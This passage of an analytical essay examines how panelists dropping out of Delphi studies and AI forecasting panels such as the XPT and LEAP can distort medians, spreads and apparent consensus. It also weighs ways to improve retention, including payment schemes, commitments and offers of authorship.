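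*Development and Preliminary Face and Content Validation* reports that 56% of participants dropped out after round 1 of a study on questionnaires about complementary medicine. Its authors thought that those who left might have had less expertise and interest, so the loss did not seem to have harmed the results. This is the optimistic possibility Rowe and Wright raised, that a panel improves as its weaker members leave.

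The same reasoning is less reassuring for a panel on AI. Someone who expects AI to change little has less reason to spend an hour a month forecasting its effects. If such people lose interest sooner, a panel will lose some of its sceptics even if none of them feels outnumbered, and this could bias the results as much as dissenters leaving in frustration. Lack of time could have a similar effect if the busiest panelists, such as those building the newest AI systems, have different expectations from the rest.

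### Disagreement with the group

Disagreement is the least supported explanation for dropout. It was not among the main reasons people gave in the German-language or South African surveys. That is only weak evidence against it, since people may not want to admit that they left because others disagreed with them, and those who felt most alienated are unlikely to answer a follow-up survey.

The timing of dropout is another problem for the claim. Panelists can't react to being in a minority until they know they are in one, and in many Delphi studies they learn this only when they open the second questionnaire. In *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, for example, participants saw the distribution of first-round scores during round 2. Anyone who ignored the invitation to round 2 of such a study would have left without seeing the other answers.

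Losses are often concentrated between the first two rounds. The study of stigmatising labels lost 20 of its 48 participants then and only two more before the third round. The diet study lost eight of 23 and then two of the remaining 15. If the feedback arrived with the second questionnaire, most of these people left too early for it to have discouraged them, though some panelists will know from the start that their views are unusual in their field. The trial-metrics study had the opposite pattern, losing 26 people after round 1 and 40 after round 2, which would fit either discouragement or fatigue.

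Some panelists who are uncomfortable being in the minority may stay and give in rather than leave. Schifano and Niederberger list agreeing with the majority to end the study as one way panelists save effort. They also describe research by Barrios and colleagues, who found that participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when more than 75% of the group agreed.

Belton and colleagues ran an experiment that came close to testing how people react to being outnumbered. They asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about current events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. Each participant then saw other people's answers and reasons, and could revise their own answer. Two-thirds of the answers shown were always the opposite of the participant's own.

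Everyone in the experiment was thus in a minority, in a group that appeared to have between 7 and 19 members. Participants found the task moderately demanding, with a median workload score of 53 out of 100, and larger groups did not appear to demotivate them. But the experiment had no majority members to compare them with, and it took place in one sitting, so nobody had a later round to skip. A new version could randomly show some people mostly agreement and others mostly disagreement, then invite everyone back a week later. Comparing the two return rates would give much better evidence than anything now available.

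### Differences between groups

Dropout varies between groups of panelists, but no group always has the highest rate. In *Developing a Core Outcome Set for the Evaluation of Remote Patient Monitoring*, 56 of 58 patients completed all three rounds, compared with 15 of 27 health care providers and four of eight insurers. *Defining and evaluating novel procedures for involving patients* reports that a Delphi study of tinnitus kept 85% of its patients and 90% of its professionals from the first round to the second. The same paper cites a study that kept 35 of 51 professionals and none of its 24 patients.

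These contrasts suggest that a study's subject and design affect who stays at least as much as any fixed trait of patients or professionals. *Recruiting and retaining participants in e-Delphi surveys for core outcome set development* (Hall, Smith and colleagues, 2018) lists language barriers and time-consuming rounds among the things that can deter participants. In an international AI panel questioned only in English, less fluent panelists might therefore drop out more often.

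In long-running studies of ageing, Wagner and colleagues found that people with less education, poorer health or fewer social contacts are among those more likely to leave. Most of these traits do little to predict dropout among AI experts. Another predictor, having already missed a round, probably also applies to them.

The XPT is the clearest case in AI forecasting. In it, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, a gap much too large to be due to chance. The two groups disagreed about AI risk, so any average across both would shift as the experts left.

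The gap does not show that dropout was related to views within either group. The experts who left may have had much the same range of opinions about AI as those who stayed, or they may have been the most worried or the least worried. Counts of completers are consistent with all three possibilities.

The XPT's organisers could test whether forecasters who left differed from those who stayed, because forecasters gave their first estimates alone, before anyone could influence or discourage them. At least 32 others estimated the risk of extinction from AI besides the 39 experts who completed every stage. Comparing the two groups would usually detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations or more, but might miss a smaller difference that could still matter.

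A tournament can also help answer Rowe and Wright's question about whether the worst panelists leave, because organisers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. In the XPT, the superforecasters, who had qualified through their past accuracy, were the most likely to stay. This is only indirect evidence that the less accurate forecasters left, since most of the experts had no comparable record. Comparing dropouts' scores on the short-range questions with the scores of those who stayed would give more direct evidence.

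### Whether openness to unusual ideas kept experts in the XPT

One reader of the XPT's results has conjectured that personality links the experts' high dropout rate to their high estimates of existential risk. Spending months on unusual forecasting questions was a much stranger choice for experts with no forecasting habit than for superforecasters, who already forecast as a hobby, and the dropout rate may show that many experts had second thoughts. On this view, the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more willing to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

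This is a guess about both who joins and who stays, and the dropout rate alone doesn't support either part very strongly. Experts with demanding jobs might leave at the same rate whatever their personalities. The participant who withdrew after tiring of repeating the same scepticism is one case that supports the guess, but that person might have stayed in a livelier team.

The reader who proposed the idea also suggested ways to test it, such as giving all participants a standard personality test. This would show whether the experts were more open than the superforecasters and whether the people most concerned about AI were the most open. Those who dropped out would also have to take the test, or the results could not show whether openness affected who stayed.

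Another suggestion is to recruit a further group, such as academics with no background in existential risk, for an equally long tournament. A quick opinion poll would not be a fair comparison because it requires far less commitment. If these academics also gave high estimates after volunteering for months of debate, it would be more credible that the experts' forecasts were high because unusually open people had chosen to take part.

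The organisers would not need to recruit anyone to test whether openness affected who stayed. If openness kept experts in the tournament and also raised their estimates, those who completed it should have given higher first-stage estimates of AI risk than those in the same field who left. Even if there were no such difference, openness could still have influenced who agreed to take part.

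## How dropout can look like growing agreement

When panelists with unusual forecasts drop out, a panel's answers can be closer together in the last round than in the first, even if nobody has changed their mind. Readers can mistake this for growing agreement. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but simple arithmetic shows how large the distortion could be in a given study.

### A panel where nobody changes their mind

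Suppose twenty panelists estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Five say 1%, five say 5%, five say 10% and five say 40%. The median is 7.5%, halfway between the tenth and eleventh answers. The interquartile range, a common measure of disagreement, is the width of the middle half of the answers. One way to calculate it is to subtract the median of the lower ten answers (3%) from the median of the upper ten (25%), which gives 22 percentage points.

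Before round 2, three of the people at 1% and three of the people at 40% leave. The other 14 repeat their forecasts exactly. The lower seven answers are now two at 1% and five at 5%, with a median of 5%. The upper seven are five at 10% and two at 40%, with a median of 10%. The interquartile range has therefore fallen from 22 points to 5, while the panel's median is still 7.5%. The forecasts still range from 1% to 40%, but anyone who saw only the median and interquartile range would think that the panelists had settled most of their differences.

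The size of the fall depends partly on how the researcher calculates quartiles. Excel's standard function gives 13.5 points in round 1 instead of 22, but the same 5 points in round 2.

Suppose instead that four of the five people at 40% leave and everyone else stays. The mean falls from 14% to 7.5%, and the median from 7.5% to 5%. The panel appears much less worried about AI, but again nobody has changed their forecast.

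The table adds a case in which people in the middle leave.

| Who leaves after round 1 | People left | Mean | Median | Interquartile range | Standard deviation | Share answering 5% or 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 20 | 14% | 7.5% | 22 points | 15.3 points | 50% |
| Three at 1% and three at 40% | 14 | 11.2% | 7.5% | 5 points | 12.1 points | 71% |
| Four at 40% | 16 | 7.5% | 5% | 9 points | 9.1 points | 63% |
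| Three at 5% and three at 10% | 14 | 16.8% | 7.5% | 39 points | 17.5 points | 29% |

### Separating revision from composition

A change in the mean between two rounds has two parts. The revision effect comes from the same people changing their answers, and the composition effect comes from a change in who is answering.

Let *d* be the share of round 1 panelists who leave. Let *S₁* be the round 1 mean of those who stay, and *L₁* the round 1 mean of those who leave. The round 1 mean for the whole panel is then:

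(1 − *d*) × *S₁* + *d* × *L₁*

Only the stayers answer round 2, so the round 2 mean is their new mean, *S₂*. Subtracting the round 1 mean from *S₂* and rearranging gives:

change in the mean = (*S₂* − *S₁*) + *d* × (*S₁* − *L₁*)

The first term is the revision effect. The second is the composition effect, which equals the dropout rate times the difference between the stayers' and leavers' round 1 means.

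When four of the five panelists who forecast 40% leave, the dropout rate is 0.2, the stayers' round 1 mean is 7.5% and the leavers' is 40%. The composition effect is 0.2 × (7.5 − 40), or −6.5 percentage points, which accounts for the whole fall from 14% to 7.5%.

The two effects can also move the mean in opposite directions. Suppose the 16 stayers read alarming news and raise their forecasts by an average of 2 points. The panel's mean still falls, from 14% to 9.5%, because the composition effect is larger than the revision. Concern would appear to have fallen in the published figures, although the stayers had become more concerned on average.

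By this formula, if leavers and stayers differed by 10 points in round 1, a 21% dropout rate, as in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, would shift the mean by about 2 points. A 51% rate, as among the XPT's experts, would shift it by about 5 points.

If some people answer round 2 but not round 1, the formula needs a third term, equal to their share of the round 2 answers multiplied by the difference between their mean and the stayers' round 2 mean. In the European policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues, 45% of the first panel left and 37% of the second panel was new, so the terms for leavers and newcomers could both have been large.

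The revision effect covers only the panelists who stayed. Those who left might have revised their forecasts differently, so the effect may differ from the change the full panel would have made.

For medians, the composition effect is still the difference between the whole panel's round 1 median and the stayers' round 1 median, but it doesn't generally equal the dropout rate times the gap between stayers and leavers, as it does for means. When three people leave from each extreme, the composition effect is zero for the median and −2.8 points for the mean, so a steady median is poor evidence that dropout did no harm.

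### Standard deviations and agreement thresholds

When a panelist leaves, the standard deviation falls if their forecast was more than about one standard deviation from the mean and rises if it was closer. In the invented panel, the round 1 mean is 14% and the standard deviation is 15.3 points. People at 40% are 26 points from the mean, while people at 1% are only 13 points away. Losing three people at 1% would raise the standard deviation slightly, to 15.6. When three people leave from each end, it falls to 12.1, entirely because of the departures at 40%.

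This matters for questions about catastrophe, where most forecasts are low and a few are high, so the standard deviation depends mainly on whether the few high forecasters are still answering. It is much less sensitive to the disagreement between someone at 1% and someone at 5%, even though the second person thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely. The full range, from lowest to highest answer, has the opposite weakness because it stays at 39 points as long as one person remains at each end.

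Many Delphi studies instead define consensus as a minimum share of the panel giving similar answers. Suppose the organisers of the invented study had said they would declare consensus if at least 70% of panelists answered between 5% and 10%. In round 1, only 10 of the 20 panelists do. After three people leave from each extreme, 10 of the remaining 14 (71%) are in that range, so the organisers can declare consensus.

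In the worst case, everyone who leaves is outside the agreed band, and the share inside it rises from *p* to *p*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the dropout rate. A 21% dropout rate could then turn 56% agreement into 71%, and a 51% rate could turn 35% into 71%. If those who left agreed with the majority as often as those who stayed, the share would not change.

A threshold also doesn't measure how far the minority's forecasts are from the majority's. Sinha and colleagues warn that cut-off scores don't show how strongly the minority feels, so an apparent consensus may hide major disagreement. The 71% in the example would be the same if the two remaining panelists who forecast 40% had forecast 11% or 99% instead.

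A small change can be enough to cross a threshold. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* gives a real example from a three-round Delphi study. The share of panelists who agreed or strongly agreed with one item rose from 67% in round 1 to 70% in round 2 and 83% in round 3. The standard deviation of the panelists' importance ratings for that item fell from 2.21 to 1.65 and then 1.56.

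The table of results omits the number of respondents, but the percentages strongly suggest a panel of 12 in rounds 1 and 3 and a panel of 10 in round 2. If so, the number of people who agreed fell from eight in round 1 to seven in round 2, while the agreement rate rose from 67% to 70%, enough to meet a 70% threshold. The later rise to 83% looks more solid because it would mean that 10 of 12 people agreed, but some of that rise could also be a composition effect if different people answered in the two rounds.

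### When dropout widens the spread

Dropout can also make a panel look more divided. In the last row of the table of invented results, the six panelists who leave have forecasts near the middle, and the interquartile range rises from 22 points to 39. This could happen in a real AI panel if people with moderate views lost interest while those with strong views in either direction cared enough to continue.

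Dropout could hide real convergence if the people who left were moderates. Those who stayed might have moved closer together, but losing the moderates would offset this and leave the published spread unchanged. A researcher who found no narrowing might wrongly conclude that discussion had no effect.

### How the mix of forecasters changed in the XPT

The XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI and dropped out at very different rates. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to another post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

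Suppose every expert put the risk at 3% throughout the tournament, and every superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The mean forecast would be 1.62% for the 80 experts and 89 superforecasters who started, but 1.30% for the 39 experts and 72 superforecasters who completed every stage. The mean would fall by about a fifth only because experts made up a smaller share of the group.

These figures are not estimates of what actually happened. The 3% median comes from 29 AI specialists, and most of the 80 experts worked in other fields. If 2% were a better figure for the experts as a whole, the fall would be about 0.20 points instead of 0.32. Real forecasts within each group also varied widely, and a few very high ones could raise a mean far above the median.

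The pooled median would be 0.38% both before and after dropout, because superforecasters were a majority throughout, which was partly luck. If 89 experts and 80 superforecasters had started, and each group had dropped out at the rate it did in the real tournament, superforecasters would have gone from a minority to a majority, and the pooled median would have fallen from 3% to 0.38%.

Reporting the groups separately avoids this problem, because neither group's median depends on how many people remain in the other. But it doesn't protect against selective dropout within a group. If the most worried experts had left, the experts' median would have moved towards the superforecasters' without anyone being persuaded.

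Karger and colleagues nevertheless found little movement in either group's views, so apparent convergence is not the main worry when interpreting the XPT. Readers could instead underestimate how much the active experts changed their views, because the experts' final median probably includes old forecasts from people who had stopped taking part. If only the 39 experts who completed every stage revised their forecasts, and each moved by 1 point in the same direction, the mean of all 71 who answered the question about extinction from AI would move by 0.55 points, and the median might not move at all.

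This could hide modest persuasion among the people who stayed. It is less likely to have hidden a large change, because the AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the forecasters who stayed may not have changed their forecasts because they were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, on questions where events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They argue that the stalemate would be more puzzling if the forecasters had been weighing evidence methodically. As support, they report that people who were strongly concerned about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

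### Why panelists really change their answers

Panelists who stay can move closer together because they hear new arguments, notice that they misread a question, or feel pressure to conform. All of these are revision effects, but they don't all make the final answer more trustworthy. Correcting misunderstandings probably improves the panel's forecast, whereas conformity can narrow the range of answers without anyone learning anything.

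Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, asked panelists why they had changed their scores. The panelists were patients and health professionals in three Delphi surveys, on anal, stomach and prostate cancer. They used a nine-point scale to rate how important it was for clinical trials to measure each of dozens of outcomes. As usual in a Delphi study, they saw other people's scores before the second round.

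In each survey, between 84% and 97% of the panelists who stayed for the second round changed at least one score. Many of these changes were substantial, with between 60% and 90% of panelists moving at least one outcome across a boundary on the scale, such as from "important" to "critically important".

The researchers could classify 2,068 of the reasons that panelists wrote down:

| Reason for changing a score | Share of classified reasons |
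|---|---:|
| Time to reflect | 23% |
| Considering someone else's perspective | 21% |
| The outcome's impact on patients' lives or health | 19% |
| The outcome's importance | 15% |
| How specific or useful the outcome was | 10% |
| Personal experience | 8% |
| Understanding the survey or question differently | 2% |
| An error in the previous round | 1% |

Fish and colleagues call the second reason "vicarious thinking". About two-thirds of it came from seeing other people's scores, which were therefore cited in about 14% of all the classified reasons. Some of this was probably learning, since a surgeon who sees that patients rate an outcome highly learns what matters to them. But about half of the comments about other people's scores didn't specify whose scores had mattered, and some of those changes may have been conformity. Sinha and colleagues similarly warn that Delphi feedback may lead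 people towards conformity instead of a consensus of true opinions.

Having more time was a more common reason for changing answers than seeing other people's scores. This suggests that answers can change between rounds even if the feedback has no effect. Participants mentioned time most often in the prostate survey, which had 19 weeks between rounds, and least often in the anal cancer survey, which had four. With only three surveys, that pattern could easily be chance.

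Panelists' stated reasons are an imperfect guide to their true ones. Fish and colleagues note that people may not know what influenced them, or may give the reason they think researchers want. It is also harder to admit following the crowd than to claim to have reconsidered. In the largest survey, only 29% of eligible panelists gave any reason.

In all three surveys, more outcomes met the definition of consensus in round 2 than in round 1. Fish and colleagues attribute this to changed scores, though dropout could also have contributed. The figures don't suggest that it was the main cause:

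| Survey | Dropout between rounds | Outcomes reaching consensus in round 1 | Of those rated in both rounds, outcomes reaching consensus in round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anal cancer | 19% | 12 | 13 |
| Stomach cancer | 31% | 11 | 13 |
| Prostate cancer | 9% | 9 | 13 |

The prostate survey had the lowest dropout rate and the largest increase in agreement. Comparing only the panelists who answered both rounds would show much more clearly how much of each survey's increase came from people changing their answers.

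Misunderstandings accounted for few of the changes in these surveys, but they may be more common in AI forecasting, where questions can be long and technical. Murphy and colleagues excluded a LEAP question about AI in schools from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. If an organiser clarified a question like that and asked it again, the answers might move much closer together because forecasters now understood it the same way.

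LEAP also has an example of convergence that dropout cannot explain. The Forecasting Research Institute made a matched comparison of the first and eighth waves, using a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' mean forecast of AI's effect by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

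The same people answered both times, so the change came from people revising their forecasts. The data don't show why they revised, or whether the people who had left would have moved in the same way. Participants also moved in different directions, with 15% raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one.

### Questions decided by the panel's later opinion

On most forecasting questions, dropout can distort the panel's forecast but does not affect the correct answer. However, LEAP's organisers will settle some questions by asking the panel, so dropout could also change the correct answers to those questions.

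In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI. The panelists then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress, a question the organisers plan to ask the panel in December 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress.

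Suppose that without dropout, 100 people would be on the panel in 2030 and 30 of them would choose "rapid". If 15 of those 30 leave and everyone else stays, only 15 of the remaining 85 choose it, or 18%, even though AI's capabilities are the same. Someone who forecast 30% would have been right about the original panel but would score worse than someone who forecast 18%.

Murphy and colleagues write that if the panel's mix of fields changes significantly, or the panel is no longer available, the organisers will recruit a panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy experts. They may need to do this even if nobody else leaves, because the 339 experts from the first three waves already differed from that mix, with 22% computer scientists and 20% economists.

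This safeguard would help if economists left in large numbers, but not if the 15 leavers in the example came proportionally from every field. Murphy and colleagues found that differences in forecasts between the four fields were small and rarely statistically significant. Most of the disagreement is therefore within fields, where the safeguard doesn't help.

Who votes matters especially because people disagree about what the scenarios mean. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) argued that even the slow scenario assumed very aggressive progress. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's organisers, replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. Losing half of an AI panel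 could change the result a great deal, whereas losing half of the volcanologists would hardly change it because nearly all of them would agree.

Expecting rapid progress is also different from expecting other people to say that progress has been rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post by titotal, gives the example of a forecaster who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forecaster thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it otherwise. The overall chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

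LEAP actually asked for the share of panelists who would choose each scenario, but the same arithmetic applies if 90% and 20% are the expected shares in the two cases. The best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is again 36%. If the forecaster also expects half of the people who would choose "rapid" to leave before 2030, the expected shares fall from 90% to 82% and from 20% to 11%. The best forecast then falls to about 27%, even though the forecaster's view of AI has not changed.

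The organisers originally reported the 23% average as the chance of rapid progress. After Bouchard and titotal raised the problem, the organisers corrected the wording to say it was the expected share of panelists. They also defended asking the question this way. Forecasters earn prizes for accuracy, and a direct question about whether progress will be "rapid" has no agreed answer to score them against. Asking what others will say also separates the panel's expected view from that of a stubborn individual who would choose "rapid" whatever happened.

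titotal recommended asking for each person's own probability of rapid progress as well as a forecast of the panel's answer. The organisers could still score the forecast of the panel's answer, while the probability would give a record of each expert's beliefs that later dropout could not affect.

A milder version of the problem arose in the XPT. According to Hadshar, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. If the organisers took those forecasts from a late stage, dropout could have affected who scored well.

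A majority threshold makes the result even more sensitive to dropout. In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this as a commercially available system that beats highly skilled professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Suppose that 48 of 100 panelists agree one year. If 10 of the 52 who don't agree leave before the next survey, 48 of the remaining 90 agree, or 53%. That survey would set the panel's date for artificial general intelligence, even though no new AI system had appeared and no panelist had changed their mind.

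The median expert's forecast for that date was 2050, assuming it comes this century. LEAP's organisers have promised to run the panel for at least three years from 2025. If the panel still exists in 2050, many of the people voting will probably have joined long after the forecasts were made.

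## Keeping panelists to the last round

Organisers can try to prevent dropout by asking for a commitment in advance, paying panelists, giving them less to do and reminding them of deadlines. Any of these can also change who joins the panel, or keep people who no longer think hard about their answers. No AI forecasting exercise appears to have tested its incentives by random assignment, so the best experimental evidence comes from long-running surveys of the general public. Wagner and colleagues summarise many of these. AI experts tend to be better paid than the people in those surveys, and may respond differently.

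### Before the first round

Telling people honestly how much work a study involves puts some of them off. Wagner and colleagues describe several web survey experiments in which people were less likely to take part when the invitation announced a longer questionnaire. But understating the workload may only postpone the loss. Wagner and colleagues also reproduce results from Yan (2025), who asked respondents at the end of a survey's first wave how burdensome it had felt. Of those who felt no burden, 72% answered the second wave, compared with 52% of those who felt somewhat or very burdened. The gap was still 19 points in the fourth wave. However, the burdened group had only 128 people, and they may have been less keen from the start.

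LEAP's surveys took the median expert only a few minutes longer than promised, so the overrun probably explains little of the panel's large loss after the first wave. Organisers can estimate completion time realistically by having a few people take the whole survey first. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts, mainly to check that the questions made sense. The testers explained their reasoning aloud as they answered, which slows people down, so organisers who want an accurate time should also run a silent test.

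*Development of a core outcome set for congenital pulmonary airway malformations* (Hermelijn, Kersten and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for a three-round Delphi study on a rare lung condition in infants. Before round 1, the researchers would email everyone who had agreed to take part to explain the procedure and stress the importance of finishing each round on time. They wanted at least 12 people in each group in the last round and hoped that 75% would complete each round, so they set minimums of 16 per group for round 2 and 21 for round 1. Recruiting extra people helps keep the final panel large enough, but it doesn't make the people who remain more representative.

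Sinha and colleagues suggest going further, by sending a preliminary invitation and admitting only the people who reply to it. This should lower measured dropout, but mostly by selecting people who would have stayed anyway. Stated intentions do predict participation. *Predicting Future Participation in AmeriSpeak Panel* (Kolenikov, Dutwin and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,366 members of an American survey panel who were asked how likely they were to answer future surveys. In an illustration from its statistical model, a survey with a 20% response rate among people who had said "extremely likely" would get 4% if the same people had said "not at all" or "somewhat" likely.

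Suppose 100 experts are willing to answer round 1 of an AI study. Half put the chance of some milestone at 60% and half at 20%, so their mean forecast is 40%. Ten of the first group and 30 of the second don't want to do another round. If the organiser invites everyone, 40% drop out after round 1 and the mean rises to about 47%. If the organiser asks for a commitment to both rounds first and those 40 people decline, nobody drops out and the mean is about 47% in both rounds. The final panel is the same either way, but an organiser who asks for the commitment never collects the 40 other forecasts, and so can't see that they were lower on average.

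A simple remedy is to ask everyone for their field and one or two quick forecasts before asking them to commit. The organiser can then compare those who decline with those who agree. Some people will ignore even a two-minute survey, but the organiser would still learn about more of the people who decline than with an invitation alone.

Who chooses to join an AI panel can skew its results. Murphy and colleagues report that 28% of the experts who answered LEAP's first wave had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving this group less weight barely changed LEAP's results, though it might matter more in another panel.

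LEAP's organisers selected their public panel more deliberately, first inviting about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in their earlier projects, some of which had lasted several weeks. This probably helped retention, but it left too few older Republicans and people without a college education, so the organisers had to recruit more of both. They also checked whether members who had forecast accurately in other studies expected faster or slower AI progress than those who had forecast poorly, and found no consistent difference. This suggests that the panel's level of forecasting skill didn't skew its predictions, but the check doesn't compare engaged people with the less engaged people whom the organisers never invited.

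### Payment

LEAP offers experts $2,000 for a full year of about 12 surveys and pays in proportion to the number they complete, or $166.67 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much. The table compares these payments with the time people spent and the fall in completions from the second wave to the third.

| Group | Payment per survey | Median time | Payment per hour | Fall in completions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
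| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 | 4% |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 | 3.5% |
| Members of the public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 | 3.8% |

The recorded times are probably too low, which would make the hourly figures too high.

Experts earned $227 an hour and members of the public $17, yet completions in the two groups fell at almost the same rate. Pay may still affect dropout. The public panel consisted largely of people with a record of sticking with such projects, and $17 an hour may matter more to them than $227 does to a well-paid expert. Since everyone in a group gets the same rate, LEAP's data can't show how many experts would have left if the organisers had paid them less.

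The same fee may also appeal to some experts more than others. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited to LEAP but only 8% of those who answered the first wave. High salaries might explain part of this gap, but so might long working hours or employers' rules about outside work.

The timing of payments matters as well as the amount. Suppose a three-round study has a budget of $300 for each panelist who finishes. The table shows what a panelist would earn under four payment schemes.

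| Scheme | Round 1 only | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 1 and 3 | All three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $300 in advance | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $100 per round | $100 | $200 | $200 | $300 |
| $300 on completion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $50 per round and $150 on completion | $50 | $100 | $100 | $300 |

A panelist might value the time each round takes at $110 and have joined partly out of curiosity that has since worn off. After round 1, payment in advance gives this person no financial reason to return, and $100 per round is slightly too little. Payment on completion is enough, because finishing the two remaining rounds earns $300 for $220 worth of time.

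The completion payment has drawbacks, though. The whole study would take $330 worth of time, so someone interested only in the money would not join for $300. A panelist who misses round 2 would earn nothing by returning for round 3, and one who stays only for the $300 has an incentive to rush through the last round. The mixed scheme would keep the same panelist after round 1, and it pays something to people who miss a round. But no scheme in the table pays more for a careful answer than for a careless one.

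LEAP's organisers try to reward care by adding prizes for accuracy. They use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. One such rule penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, but 0.25 for saying 10% or 50%. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work by Karger and others in which proper scoring rules led to more accurate forecasts than no incentive.

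An accuracy prize is a relatively weak incentive to return for later rounds. If a question is about 2030, the organiser can't award the prize until then. Panelists who leave after submitting a forecast may still be eligible, and those who expect to score badly have little reason to stay. In a Delphi study, panelists who want a decent score for little work can copy the group's median, which would make the panel's answers converge.

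The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, to avoid waiting decades for questions to resolve. But this incentive to stay is most effective for people who think they understand the other forecasters. Someone with an unusual view may find it tedious to predict opinions they consider wrong.

LEAP's organisers also award prizes in each wave for the best written rationales, which human judges and language models score. Panelists can win these without waiting for an event to happen. The organisers keep the criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their rationales to them, but this also leaves panelists unsure exactly what kind of effort will win. Among superforecasters, 47% of rationales exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% among experts, even though superforecasters earned half as much per survey. Length is a poor measure of thought, but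 the difference suggests that the fee doesn't determine how much people write.

### Experiments on incentives

In surveys of the general public, larger payments usually increase participation, but not in proportion to their size. Wagner and colleagues report that Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn (2025) found a larger incentive helped only among people who had missed the previous wave. This suggests an AI panel could save money by offering extra only to people who have missed a round. Panelists might learn to hold out for the higher offer, though one study of extra payments to reluctant respondents found no sign of this. AI researchers often know each other, so the more regular panelists might still find out about the extra payments and resent them.

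In one-off surveys, paying in advance usually works better than promising payment later, but results from surveys with several waves are mixed. Décieux and colleagues (2025) found that paying in advance raised participation, but that consistently paying afterwards was more cost-effective and better for retention. An AI forecasting panel that pays after each survey, as LEAP does, therefore has no clear reason to switch.

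A bonus for replying early is another option. McGonagle and colleagues (2023) found that such bonuses increased overall participation as well as early replies. Early-reply bonuses would be especially useful in a Delphi study, where the organiser can't summarise a round until it closes. But a forecaster who needs a week to research a difficult question should not miss out on the bonus for taking that time.

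Wagner and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about how incentives affect who stays than about how they affect the retention rate. Who stays matters more for preventing bias. A payment that raised retention from 70% to 85% could make a panel less representative if the additional panelists who stayed all held similar views.

### Authorship

Saeri and colleagues made many of their panelists coauthors, a reward that costs nothing. The paper has 188 authors, five of whom formed the core research team. If the rest were all panelists, 183 of the 272 experts became authors. The acknowledgements name 54 more experts and thank others who chose to remain anonymous.

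The paper's contribution statement credits the other authors with taking part in the investigation and reviewing and editing the text. It does not specify whether they had to complete all three rounds. Of the 214 people who did, at least 31 did not become authors. The offer of authorship probably contributed to the study's high retention, but the study had no comparison group without the offer, and the pre-filled answers and monthly schedule may also have helped.

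Authorship may be worth more to a junior academic who needs publications than to an engineer at an AI company, who may not need them or may need an employer's permission to sign. Of the panelists whose type of organisation is known, 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI. Recruitment could easily have produced the same imbalance without any offer of authorship.

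A panelist's opinions may also affect whether they want to be listed as an author. The paper concludes that the findings call for "urgent, concrete action" on AI risk, and someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated might not want their name on that, which would give them less reason to return. To avoid this, organisers could credit panelists as a named group that supplied forecasts, without implying that every member endorses the conclusions. The first invitation should also state the conditions for authorship and make clear that nobody has to agree with the majority. If the only condition is completing every round, a panelist can earn authorship by resubmitting old answers, as they could with a completion payment.

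Publishing panelists' names also makes anonymity harder to protect. Saeri and colleagues removed identities from the answers, reported only aggregate answers in the paper, and published comments without names. But only two of the panelists whose region is known were from Africa and three from Latin America. If a public dataset listed each panelist's region beside their ratings, readers could use the list of authors to work out who gave those ratings. Organisers can prevent this by leaving out such details or merging small categories. They should also tell panelists before round 1 what will be published, since people who fear exposure may give safer answers or drop out.

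Sinha and colleagues suggest a more modest version, in which the publication lists only those who completed every round or agreed to the final statement. The first option rewards people for finishing, but listing only those who agreed could make the consensus look broader than it was, unless the organisers also list the people who finished and disagreed.

### The length and spacing of rounds

Splitting a long survey into shorter ones makes each less tiring but gives people more chances to leave. Suppose an organiser replaces two long rounds with four short ones. If 15% of panelists would have left between the long rounds, and 6% leave between each short round and the next, about 83% reach the last round instead of 85%.

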